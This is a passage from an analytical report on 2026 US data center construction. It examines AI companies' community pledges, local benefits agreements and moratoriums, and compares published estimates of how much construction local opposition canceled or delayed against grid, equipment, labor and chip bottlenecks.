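Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform company buys $10 billion of chips to lease to an AI company, using $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its owners. By the end of the lease, the AI company's payments have reduced the debt to $3 billion. The lenders expected the chips to be worth $3.5 billion by then, but demand has fallen and the chips sell for $1 billion. The owners get nothing from the sale, and the lenders are still owed $2 billion.

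Nvidia did not define "25% of an opportunity" in its announcement, so its support could cover all of that shortfall or less than half of it. If the phrase means 25% of the original $10 billion, Nvidia would cover up to $2.5 billion, which is more than the shortfall. If it means 25% of the expected resale value, Nvidia would pay $875 million and the lenders would lose $1.125 billion.

In either case, Nvidia sold the chips years earlier and keeps the money. Under the broader reading, Nvidia could lose about $125 billion if it supported all $500 billion of projects to the maximum, which is slightly less than two quarters of profit at its autumn 2026 rate. It could probably survive that, but the payments would come due when its chip sales were also falling.

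The lenders would lose more if the AI company failed early in the lease, while most of the debt was unpaid. A guarantor might then have to pay, as Google would for the Nexus campus. Without a guarantor, the lenders would need a new customer for the chips. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, considers Nvidia's chips unusually good collateral because they can move from one operator to another. Nvidia points out that its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use.

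That is reassuring if one AI company fails while the others keep growing, but much less so if demand falls across the industry, since many lenders would be looking for new customers at the same time. The A100 has lasted this long during a boom, so its record can't show how well old chips would hold their value in a slump.

Many of the lenders invest people's retirement savings. An insurer's own capital normally absorbs losses before its customers lose anything, but people whose retirement accounts hold the debt through a fund have no such protection. The Next Web wrote that the towns that refused data centers won't hold the debt. Their governments won't, but some of their residents may have lent to a data center elsewhere without knowing it.

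## What companies offered, and the argument over pauses

Lenders to new data centers want permits before they commit, so AI companies need to win over towns as well as investors. In 2026 the largest companies made public offers to the places that host their data centers. Most of the offers responded to complaints about bills, water or secrecy, but few gave a town anything it could enforce.

### Pledges on power and water

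In January, Microsoft made its main offer in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), which lists commitments on electricity, water, jobs, taxes and training. The company promised to ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. A Microsoft handout (2026) adds that the company won't ask municipalities to lower their property tax rates.

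The plan covers data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so buildings it leases from others seem to fall outside it. Microsoft also promised to improve its "water-use intensity", the water it uses per unit of activity, by 40% by 2030. If its computing grows by more than two-thirds in that time, its total water use will still rise. The company will publish useful water figures for each region, but a town would need figures for its own site.

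Anthropic went further on electricity prices. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and, where it hasn't brought enough new power supply online, to cover the effect of its demand on other customers' prices. Special rates for large customers usually leave out that effect, which is the hardest to measure. Anthropic plans to estimate it with utilities and outside experts but has published no formula. The pledge applies to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company is still "exploring" what to do.

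Governor Abbott's August freeze on grid connections in Texas quickly led many companies to make similar promises. The Texas Tribune reported that at least 43 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, publicly supported his audit. Their support may have been sincere, since the audit could help serious developers, but they also needed the governor's goodwill.

OpenAI (2026) wrote to Abbott four days after his directive, promising to pay for the infrastructure its projects require, support new power plants, minimize water use, work with host communities and provide accurate information. The letter contains no sums, deadlines or penalties. OpenAI wrote that Abbott's standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in its work, in which case the letter commits the company to little new.

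Amazon's contract with NIPSCO, an Indiana utility, is much firmer because NIPSCO can bill Amazon under it, while Texas households cannot bill OpenAI. Amazon agreed to pay fees for existing power lines and to cover the cost of any new plants and lines its data centers need. According to Amazon, NIPSCO expects this to save its existing customers about $1 billion over 15 years, or roughly $67 million a year.

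*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that protection for electricity customers must go beyond voluntary pledges. When it appeared in late July, a bill on the subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had recently advanced in the House of Representatives.

### Meta's billion dollars

Meta announced a $1 billion fund for the communities where it builds. *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentions the fund in one sentence and gives no amount or terms. A Meta spokesman told Mirror Indy, an Indianapolis news site, that the money will be available in every US community where Meta owns and operates a data center. So a town that turns Meta away would presumably get nothing.

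The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns* points out that Meta didn't say how many years the money has to last, who will decide how to spend it or who will audit the spending. The fund is still far larger than Meta's existing grants program, which had given about $94 million to 3,700 projects by March, according to Meta (2026), or about $25,000 each.

Zuckerberg's main example of a town that gained is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where teachers received $50,000 bonuses this year. The money came from a one-cent sales tax that the parish created in 1968, so the bonuses are better evidence for taxing data centers than for accepting donations from them. Because the tax applies to construction spending, the revenue should fall sharply when the work ends, which Meta expects in 2030.

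Meta's promises in Lebanon, Indiana, are more specific. It is giving $1 million a year for 20 years to help families in need with energy costs. It will also pay the city $1.5 million a year for each completed phase of the project, according to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2026). If all six possible phases are built, those payments would total $9 million a year.

### The end of some secret talks

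Microsoft said in March that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported. Amazon followed on 2 October. By 11 November Google had also announced plans to end or phase out such agreements, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026). The Atlanta station had earlier obtained a Google agreement with a Georgia water authority that contained many pages of redactions.

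Amazon also announced money for communities, but accounts of it differ. WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) describes a new $1 billion investment program. InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on BBC News, describes more than $1 billion already spent over the previous three years. It's unclear how much of the money is new.

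The new policies may leave old agreements in place. A 2023 agreement with Amazon barred Pima County, Arizona, from revealing that the two were even discussing a project, except where public records law required it. When Amazon changed its policy, it didn't say whether it had released governments from such agreements, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

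Spotlight PA (2026) found that other developers still consider secrecy agreements normal in Pennsylvania, where the state House has passed a bill against them. The big technology companies lease many of their data centers, so a developer that hopes to lease a building to Amazon could still ask a town for secrecy unless Amazon forbids it.

### What St. Louis negotiated

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on its project, usually in return for approval. The local government may be able to enforce this contract, unlike a pledge.

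In April 2026 St. Louis approved a permit for a data center at an old warehouse near the Armory, a landmark the developer plans to turn into offices. The data center would draw about 120 MW. The city published the permit's conditions and the main terms of a community benefits agreement.

The permit requires closed-loop cooling and limits backup generator tests to certain weekday hours. At least half of the site's energy must come from renewable sources within five years of opening. If the developer breaks a condition and doesn't fix the problem, the city can revoke permission to occupy the building.

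Under the agreement, the developer pays $30 per square foot of data center, which the city estimated at $15 million. The money goes to a city fund for paths, internet access and environmental projects. The developer also promises not to seek local tax abatements and to disclose its tenants unless national security prevents it. It has to provide at least 25 jobs in the first year, 50 in the second and 100 in each year after that, for 20 years in all.

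The terms set some penalties in advance, so the city wouldn't have to prove its losses in court. The developer owes $2,000 for each of the 100 promised jobs it doesn't create. If tax revenue hasn't reached the projected level by 2029, the developer also owes $15,000 for every $100,000 of the yearly shortfall. These penalties are small. The developer would owe $200,000 if it created none of the jobs, and $1.5 million if tax revenue fell $10 million short of the projection.

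Losing the occupancy permit would hurt far more, because it would stop the rent that repays the lenders. But it would also hurt St. Louis, which expects $27.4 million in taxes from the project in the first year, plus $33.4 million for its public schools. The city may therefore tolerate a noisy generator rather than revoke the permit.

The agreement's enforcement terms also lacked provisions on lawsuits or termination, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments. The guide suggests that the parties may still have been negotiating those clauses.

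Residents and business owners appealed against the permit, according to the St. Louis American's *Armory data center approval challenged* (2026). On 30 July the city's Board of Adjustment unanimously upheld the permit and added conditions, including that the site supply at least 2% of its own power from renewable sources. By then the estimated payment had risen to $15.7 million, as Fortune (2026) reported.

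### What other places received and gave up

The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements, most of which it had to obtain through public records requests. They vary widely in what the local government gave in return:

| Place | Developer's main payment | What the local government gave | If the developer breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | No tax break in the agreement | Time to fix the problem, then court |
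| St. Louis, Missouri | About $15 million | No tax break | Preset penalties; loss of occupancy permit |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million over 10 years | Long abatement of tax on equipment | Mediation, then court, with limited damages |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years | City can end the agreement or sue |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | Frozen zoning rules | 60 days to fix the problem, arbitration, then court |

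Cedar Rapids expects its rebate to be worth about $529 million to the developer, so the $18 million fund returns a little over three cents for each dollar of tax the city gives up. The city would still keep hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax, and it may have believed that the developer would otherwise go elsewhere. But residents who hear only about the fund will be badly misled about who is paying whom.

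Lancaster's agreement is stronger in some respects. A letter of credit, which is a bank guarantee, secures the $20 million, and the developers may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. But the agreement sets no decibel limit and allows noise complaints only once every two years. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* warns that enforcement of such agreements can depend on local political will, because the city has to act against the developer.

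An agreement can also protect a developer from a later ban. Frederick County in effect traded away part of its power to restrict the project later. Under its agreement, any new county rule that restricts the project automatically counts as a breach by the county and suspends the developer's deadlines.

### Do concessions win approval?

Companies' concessions sometimes help with officials. In Ferguson, Missouri, a $1.8 billion project stalled in May, and the city council approved a revised version 4–3 in September despite residents' objections (Brown 2026, *Ferguson approves $1.8 billion data center project*). But the city also made large concessions, authorizing up to $1.5 billion in tax incentives. Praise for the revised terms from leaders of the St. Louis teachers' union and building trades probably made the vote easier.

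Concessions on water can fail to win approval. The developer of Project Blue, the project covered by Amazon's secrecy agreement with Pima County, offered to cool its data center mainly with reclaimed wastewater and to pay for the pipeline. Tucson's city council still voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site. The developer switched to air cooling, which needs very little water, and continued under an agreement with the county.

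Donations haven't prevented moratoriums in Indiana either. Meta gave $150,000 to two nonprofits in Jeffersonville, where it is finishing an $800 million data center. The city council passed a one-year moratorium after neighbors complained about noise, light and traffic from construction. Boone County, which includes Lebanon, adopted one in June. Meta can keep building because these moratoriums apply to new projects. Still, they weaken Zuckerberg's claim that places become more supportive when a company invests in them for the long term.

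The effect of concessions is hard to measure. Developers have reason to offer the most where opposition is strongest, so a simple comparison of approval rates would make generous offers look less useful than they are. But concessions may be losing their effect. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists said that complaints had shifted within the past 6 to 12 months from specific problems, such as noise, to general opposition.

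### Ways around a refusal

As Project Blue shows, the easiest way around a refusal is to deal with a different government for the same land. A developer can also move a project across a border. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how a project by Elon Musk's company xAI met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi. After the move, people in Memphis still breathed the same air but had even less say over the project.

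Companies can also build abroad, but building in the Gulf states adds the risks of war and of American limits on chip exports. The large projects there grew out of Gulf governments' own plans, so they are poor evidence that American towns are driving construction overseas.

Other developers generate their own electricity. Amazon plans a gas-powered campus in Pecos County, in sparsely populated West Texas, with permits for up to 7.65 GW of generation, more than seven times the computing capacity of its site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The campus could emit up to 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as seven million cars. Actual emissions would probably be lower, because reaching that ceiling at the typical gas-plant rate of roughly half a ton per megawatt-hour would require running at full power all year.

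Off-grid power lets developers bypass the utility and the queue for a connection, but a town with zoning power can still refuse a data center that has its own power plant. It helps mainly by letting developers build in remote places with few neighbors or, as in rural Texas, no zoning. State freezes on air permits can still stop these sites.

This solution can spare residents higher electricity bills, but it worsens their complaint about dirty air when the power comes from gas. Meta says it keeps electricity prices low by building its own power supply, which for its Louisiana campus means ten gas plants. In a March letter, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) asked OpenAI about gas plants totaling 13 GW for projects in New Mexico, Texas and Ohio.

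### The argument over pauses

Supporters of moratoriums say that towns need time to write rules. St. Louis, for example, approved the Armory project five months before the mayor signed general data center rules in September. The rules cover zoning, noise, water and renewable energy, according to *Mayor Cara Spencer signs Board Bill 49 on data centers* (2026). A moratorium would have let the city write the rules first and judge the project by them. AI Now recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have a real chance to take part.

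Time can also strengthen a town's position. Daniel Goetzel, a fellow at Harvard, said in St. Louis Magazine's *Experts urge communities to exercise their leverage when negotiating data center pitches* that a city or county manager negotiating a single deal is outmatched by a huge data center company. Even experienced local officials told the Federation of American Scientists they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the past six months. But a pause gives a town leverage only if the developer wants that site enough to wait. St. Louis improved its terms considerably in about a month, which suggests good lawyers can matter as much as time.

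The most practical objection is that a local pause can push a project to a county with weaker rules. The first town then loses the tax revenue, and the region may get a worse data center. AI Now accepts that projects move and concludes that states or Congress should impose the pause. It adds that a data center can raise electricity bills in other towns and states. This is a good argument for state rules but a weaker one for local moratoriums, because a town that turns a data center away may still help pay for it through higher bills.

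Opponents reply that a wider pause would also stop good projects in places that want them, as Maine's governor argued about the mill town of Jay. A state could avoid some of this harm by granting exemptions, or by setting minimum standards and letting construction continue.

**Lost tax revenue** can be substantial. St. Louis expects the Armory project to bring in $432.3 million over ten years for the city, its schools and other public bodies. Greater St. Louis, Inc., a regional business group, warns in *Business, Civic, and Labor Leaders Gather to Promote Benefits* that investment will go to places that compete for it. Supporters of pauses can answer that the revenue is merely delayed if the developer waits, and that many towns give much of it away in tax breaks. Both answers are weaker in St. Louis, which gave no local tax break and could have lost the whole sum if the developer had left.

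**Competition with China** is the industry's main national argument. Zuckerberg writes that building infrastructure is harder in the United States than in China, and Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, has said that moratoriums could weaken the country's position. This argument conflicts with the displacement argument, because the country loses little computing power if a project opens in the next county instead.

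Zuckerberg's remedy is for companies to offer communities better deals. A supporter of moratoriums could agree, and add that companies became much more generous once towns started rejecting data centers. The timing of Meta's and Amazon's offers fits that argument, but Microsoft announced its plan in January, before most of the bans.

Brookings argues that a pause achieves little unless officials use it to gather data and consult residents, and that moratoriums won't reduce the demand for computing power. Lysander's experience supports the worry about wasted time, since its committee was still studying environmental questions after the town's pause was due to end. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg argued in July that calls for moratoriums often reflect broader worries about affordability and growth, according to a Lexington Institute transcript (2026). If so, a six-month study of noise and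 water won't resolve those broader worries.

The best reply is that companies hold much of the data. Brookings itself notes that estimates vary greatly because researchers can't see companies' figures on construction and operations. Water utilities and environmental groups told the Federation of American Scientists that they had no standard reports from individual sites to check developers' promises against. A pause on applications can't force a company to publish such figures, but a town can use the time to write a rule requiring them from every future applicant.

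## How much construction the local bans delayed

Published figures seem to conflict on how much construction the local pauses delay, though the argument over them assumes they delay a lot. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, published on 6 October 2026, found that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of investment since January after sustained local opposition. On 17 October, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced that more than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects.

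Both findings can be right, because Heatmap counts every project canceled after a local fight, including many that existed only on paper, while SemiAnalysis counts only the delays that formal bans cause to projects it expects to open.

### Projects that opponents stopped or slowed

Three organizations publish national totals. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and its *Q1 2026* report count projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap counts only cancellations. So does Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

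| Who counted | Period | What happened | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | More than 50 by August | At least $260 billion |
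| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 project count comes from Fortune (2026), and the 2025 value covers only projects whose developers disclosed one. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). By value, opponents disrupted about half as much in the second quarter as in the first. The number of opposition groups jumped from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, then leveled off at 843 in the second.

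The 45 projects in the second quarter were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. That share probably overstates how often developers run into trouble, because a group that looks for opposition is more likely to notice the projects people oppose.

Cancellations rose much more steadily. Heatmap found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). About half of the $260 billion for 2026 came in the third quarter. Relae's count for that quarter was also more than double the seven it recorded a year earlier.

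Heatmap's total for that quarter, about $130 billion, is twice Relae's, even though both firms count cancellations that followed local opposition. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Johnson's article also puts all the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. The correct figure is presumably $271 billion, since $271 million is less than half a percent of Relae's total for one quarter.

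### What "blocked", "delayed" and "contested" mean

Data Center Watch defines "blocked" and "delayed" in an early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A project is blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition. It is delayed if opposition has disrupted the original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. The report covers about two years up to March 2025, and its $64 billion is unrelated to Relae's.

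Data Center Watch reclassifies a blocked project as delayed if the developer revives it. If the developer instead proposes something similar on another site nearby, Data Center Watch counts that as a new project and keeps the old one in the blocked total.

This rule greatly affects the early figures. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal near Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024 after residents fought the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. The withdrawn proposal still makes up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that the report lists as blocked. Residents got the data center moved to another site, but their opposition may have delayed construction nationally by only a few months.

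A single project, the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, accounts for $24.7 billion of the $46 billion in delayed projects. Its opponents sued over a rezoning that the county had already approved, so a count of local bans would not include it.

Heatmap calls a project contested if it faces "sustained or meaningful" local opposition, which leaves room for judgment. About half of the projects contested in 2026 were canceled. In Heatmap's August figures, the share was about 71% in Michigan and 56% in Indiana.

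These high rates apply only to projects that had already met serious opposition. In 2025, at least 99 of 770 planned projects, or 13%, were contested, according to Heatmap figures reported by Gizmodo. If half of those failed, developers would lose 6% to 7% of their planned projects. The contested share has probably grown since then.

It's also hard to know how many of the canceled projects would have gone ahead if nobody had objected. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because power supply, tax incentives and the market matter too. A developer with no tenant and no power contract loses little by canceling, and blaming local opposition is less embarrassing than admitting a lack of customers.

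### Three projects out of 21 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis compares each project with the restrictions in its area. Barkin and colleagues cite the September estimate of 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW of planned capacity inside local restrictions, or 7.5%. By October the figures had risen to about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware. The October audit leaves out the Texas permit freeze, which was a state measure.

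SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of data centers to open in the United States in 2027. The delayed 2.3 GW is about 6% of that, or roughly three weeks of openings at the same pace. This comparison overstates the bans' effect if some of the three projects weren't due until later. Most of the 2.3 GW should still be built, since the projects were delayed rather than lost.

The three projects average nearly 770 MW each, so the estimate depends heavily on individual sites, and a single one could account for the whole increase since September. If one more county stopped a campus of that size, the total would rise by a third, and if two did, it would rise by two-thirds, regardless of how many small towns had passed bans.

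The SemiAnalysis audit also seems to cover fewer bans than The Information's list, which had passed 500 by August. If the 200 bans missing from the audit held up as much capacity on average as the 300 it checked, the delay would come to about 3.8 GW, or 10% of the openings expected in 2027. The true figure is probably lower, because the bans that trackers miss tend to be in small rural townships, and SemiAnalysis follows large projects closely enough that it is unlikely to have overlooked a large project there.

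### Why most bans miss

According to the October audit, most moratoriums miss the site, the permit or the timeline.

Many bans delay little or no construction because nobody was about to build in the areas they cover. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found no data centers and only early proposals in four Indiana counties with moratoriums. Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned when its legislature voted to pause projects above 20 MW. Even where developers are active, a ban may not delay a project if it doesn't cover the developer's land, as in San Marcos, Texas.

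Other bans come too late, because the developer already has its permit and usually a vested right to build. Bans adopted in the summer of 2026 could therefore do little to delay the data centers due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues estimate that by the start of November, builders had already broken ground on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 states with the most capacity.

How long a pause delays a data center can depend on when the utility can connect the site. In a hypothetical example, a town pauses rezonings from July 2026 to July 2027, and a developer there needs two years for local approvals and 18 months for construction. If the utility can't connect the site until January 2031, the developer can apply on the day the pause ends and still finish on time. If the connection will be ready in January 2030, the same pause delays the opening by a year.

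This reasoning depends on pauses ending on schedule, and many don't. Extensions have stretched the 100-day pause in DeKalb County, Georgia, to about 20 months. In the invented example, a one-year extension would delay the first developer too, so the share of capacity at risk could grow without any new bans.

### Turning dollars into gigawatts

Heatmap's $260 billion is hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW because some announced prices include the chips and others cover only the building. That sum would buy about 7 GW at Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, which includes the computers, or 19 to 24 GW at Alvarez & Marsal's Saudi prices for the building alone.

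The few cancellation figures reported in gigawatts are smaller. The 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 would have used 4.7 GW in total, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, which averages about 190 MW per project.

Developers had disclosed plans for 241 GW by the end of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by the American Public Power Association. The 7 to 24 GW of canceled capacity would be 3% to 10% of that total, but only a third of the total was under active development. The canceled capacity would also equal roughly a fifth to nearly two-thirds of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. How much the cancellations matter therefore depends mostly on how many of these projects would have opened.

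Knuhtsen and colleagues think very few of the canceled projects would have been built. They think a project starts to look real once it has at least two of three things: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits. Most of the canceled projects had ordered no equipment and had no grid connection agreement. They argue that opponents often block speculative rezonings but rarely slow funded projects that are under way.

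They also think cancellations overstate the harm to the larger companies, which hold land in several places. A developer that expects to lose a vote will often withdraw first, so that other counties can't point to a public rejection, and then apply somewhere more likely to approve the project. Tract, for example, lost a site but moved its project elsewhere.

This argument is strong for 2026 and 2027 but weaker for later years. Towns have the most power over a project at the rezoning stage, before the developer has spent much on it. Nearly every project they stop will therefore look speculative, because a company that has lost its rezoning has no reason to order transformers. Some of those sites would have become data centers in 2029 or 2030.

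### Refusals without a ban

SemiAnalysis's audits also leave out most of the ways a local government can reject a project. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped the 16 projects on Relae's third-quarter list, but only four of them ended in a zoning ban. Seven ended in a formal denial and five in a withdrawal by the developer.

On 26 August, the board of supervisors in Pinal County, Arizona, rejected the La Osa Energy Center, a large data center with its own gas-fired power plant. The county allows data centers only in industrial areas, and the supervisors, all Republicans, refused to rezone the site even though the zoning board had recommended it. One supervisor dissented over property rights. Heatmap's *People Who Hate Renewables Hate Data Centers, Too* (2026) now counts the county as a no-go zone in practice because it hasn't approved any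 data center since adopting those rules. At least five solar projects there had already failed after local opposition.

A county like this wouldn't appear on a strict list of moratoriums and permanent bans, but developers will still avoid it. The Next Web's claim was about community consent, which is broader than bans, so the small delays in SemiAnalysis's audits can't refute it by themselves.

Construction can also go ahead after a local vote against it. Fortune reported that residents in Saline, Michigan, voted against the $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, and that construction began weeks later.

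The publishers of these figures all have a commercial interest in them. Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, advises clients on the political risks to large data center projects and charges for its full reports. Heatmap also sells its data. Both have more to offer developers if local opposition looks dangerous. SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to technology companies and investors on the promise that it can tell real projects from hype, so it has an incentive to make the public counts look unreliable. The best reason to trust its low figure is that three ordinary facts about zoning explain it, and other sources confirm all three.

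### The claim that half of 2026's capacity was canceled

A much more alarming number that spread in the spring originated with Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. Sightline found that developers planned to complete 140 projects totaling 16 GW in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported in February that the firm expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed by power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment.

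On 1 April, a Bloomberg article on the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts cited Sightline data showing that about 12 GW of data center capacity was due in the United States in 2026 and that only about 5 GW of it was under construction. Within days, other outlets had turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers were delayed or canceled. Slashdot repeated a version in which only a third of the 12 GW was under construction, although 5 GW is about 42%.

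In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the claim, arguing that Sightline's list was far too short. Using satellite images, they counted more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest hyperscale companies alone, excluding anything other developers were building for them. They also argued that the supposedly late projects had never been likely to open in 2026. Energy Abundance, for example, had announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site.

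Some public estimates also treated all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst's planned campus in San Marcos, Texas, as due in 2026, although the company had promised only the first 50 MW for that year. Using those estimates would overstate delays by more than a gigawatt.

Over six months, the firm's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that the hyperscale companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. A forecast can stay the same and still be wrong, but the criticism of the list is convincing. Even Sightline's analyst told Axios (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026) that 2026 was on track to beat the record additions of 2025.

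The bank estimates that The Next Web cited in August may have a similar problem. JPMorgan found that builders hadn't broken ground on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, while SemiAnalysis estimated that about three-quarters of it was under construction by November. New projects started in the meantime, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Both percentages could correspond to about 25 GW under construction if JPMorgan's list of planned projects totaled about 63 GW and SemiAnalysis left out the unlikely ones.

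A project that hasn't started may still be on schedule. Axios gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months, so a builder who broke ground in September 2026 could open in late 2027.

Goldman Sachs expected only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 to arrive on time. Even if that is right, local bans can't be the main reason for the delays. If half of the capacity is late and bans delay 6% of the total, the share from SemiAnalysis's figures for 2027, then bans would account for about an eighth of the late capacity.

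### Grid connections, transformers, labor and chips

Getting a grid connection takes much longer than most moratoriums last. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A developer there could wait out a one-year moratorium and several extensions without delaying the project.

Electrical equipment is another common cause of delay. It makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, according to the report Slashdot quoted, but a single missing part can hold up the whole site. Several large manufacturers of transformers and similar equipment have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead. One component of large transformers takes three to five years to arrive, and Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia won't open until 2028.

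Buyers hold their place in these queues by paying in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that deposits of 10% to 15% have become normal for on-site power systems. The big companies order early and wait less. Smaller developers can't afford to tie up that much cash years before a building earns rent, so the transformer shortage is partly a money problem for them.

Data centers also need electricians and other skilled workers, often in remote places. Companies building in Abilene, Texas, have paid inflated wages and provided housing on site. Some now assemble large sections in factories so they need fewer skilled workers on site. This can help, but not always as much as builders hope. The developer of a New Jersey data center for the AI cloud company Nebius planned to use prefabricated parts to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling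 and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the shell. By mid-December 2025, about 25 MW was running, compared with the 100 MW promised for the end of the year.

Chips can delay a data center even when the buyer has secured a supply of them. Core Scientific, which was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, had to change its plans partly because Nvidia redesigned its GB200 system. Bad weather and construction problems added to the delay, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer exploded. Core Scientific missed its target of 250 MW by the end of 2025.

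Town refusals caused none of these problems. The problems are also more widespread than bans, because every developer needs a transformer but only some need a permit from a town that has stopped issuing them.

### A funded campus that opponents slowed

Local opposition helped delay at least one very large project backed by a rich company, without any local ban. The project is Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The campus appears to be the subject of Oracle's September dispute over who should pay for power supply delays.

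The original plan was to power the site with two gas plants built there. Their permit applications capped nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.9 and just under 250 tons a year, because a plant that emits 250 tons needs a much stricter review. State officials found that without enforceable limits the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and delayed its decision from April to July 2026.

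Oracle then dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the campus depended on a single pipeline that hadn't been built. The state land office had refused to let it cross state land. In May, after environmental groups intervened, federal regulators opened a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoided state land. The pipeline company replied that there was no workable alternative.

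SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

It's hard to say how much of the two-year delay opponents caused. They produced thousands of comments and helped to slow the pipeline, but the developer had also chosen a site without enough gas and an emissions limit with almost no margin. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition "rarely kills a capitalized project of this scale outright" but can delay it enough to miss important deadlines. Missing them can be nearly as bad as cancellation for a company with a tenant waiting and a large loan to repay.

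### Construction kept growing

Georgia tops several lists of moratoriums, yet Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most construction in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026, *CBRE*), which summarizes the property firm's figures. If local bans had become the main limit on construction by that summer, building should have slowed where they were most common. Developers may be choosing Atlanta for its power and customers and running into moratoriums as a result, but dozens of local pauses hadn't yet driven them away.

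Data center construction in the main US markets was at a record, but only 1.4% of the space in finished data centers was vacant. With so little vacant space, customers would have taken more if developers had been able to supply it, so something was holding construction back. CBRE now lists local approvals among the limits, along with power and fiber-optic connections. Other industry research from August, summarized by Vincent (2026) in *Reports*, found that construction and investment were still accelerating despite community resistance and shortages of power and workers.

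Computing power has also kept growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but almost no town had passed a data center moratorium when the slowdown began.

Epoch's estimates of chip sales cover the whole world and run only to mid-2026, just before July's wave of bans. Chips can also be stored after they are sold until a building with power is ready. Most of the data centers that received those chips got their local approvals well before 2026. When a town refused a rezoning in summer 2026, the proposed data center usually couldn't have opened before 2028.

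## The November 2026 votes and the construction planned for 2028

Builders had not broken ground on most of the data centers due in 2028 when Americans voted on 3 November 2026. That day dozens of towns decided ballot measures about data centers, and several states elected governors who had promised to pause construction. The governors matter more for construction in 2028, because a governor may be able to delay permits across a state, while most of the measures covered a single town.

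### Forty of 41 ballot measures

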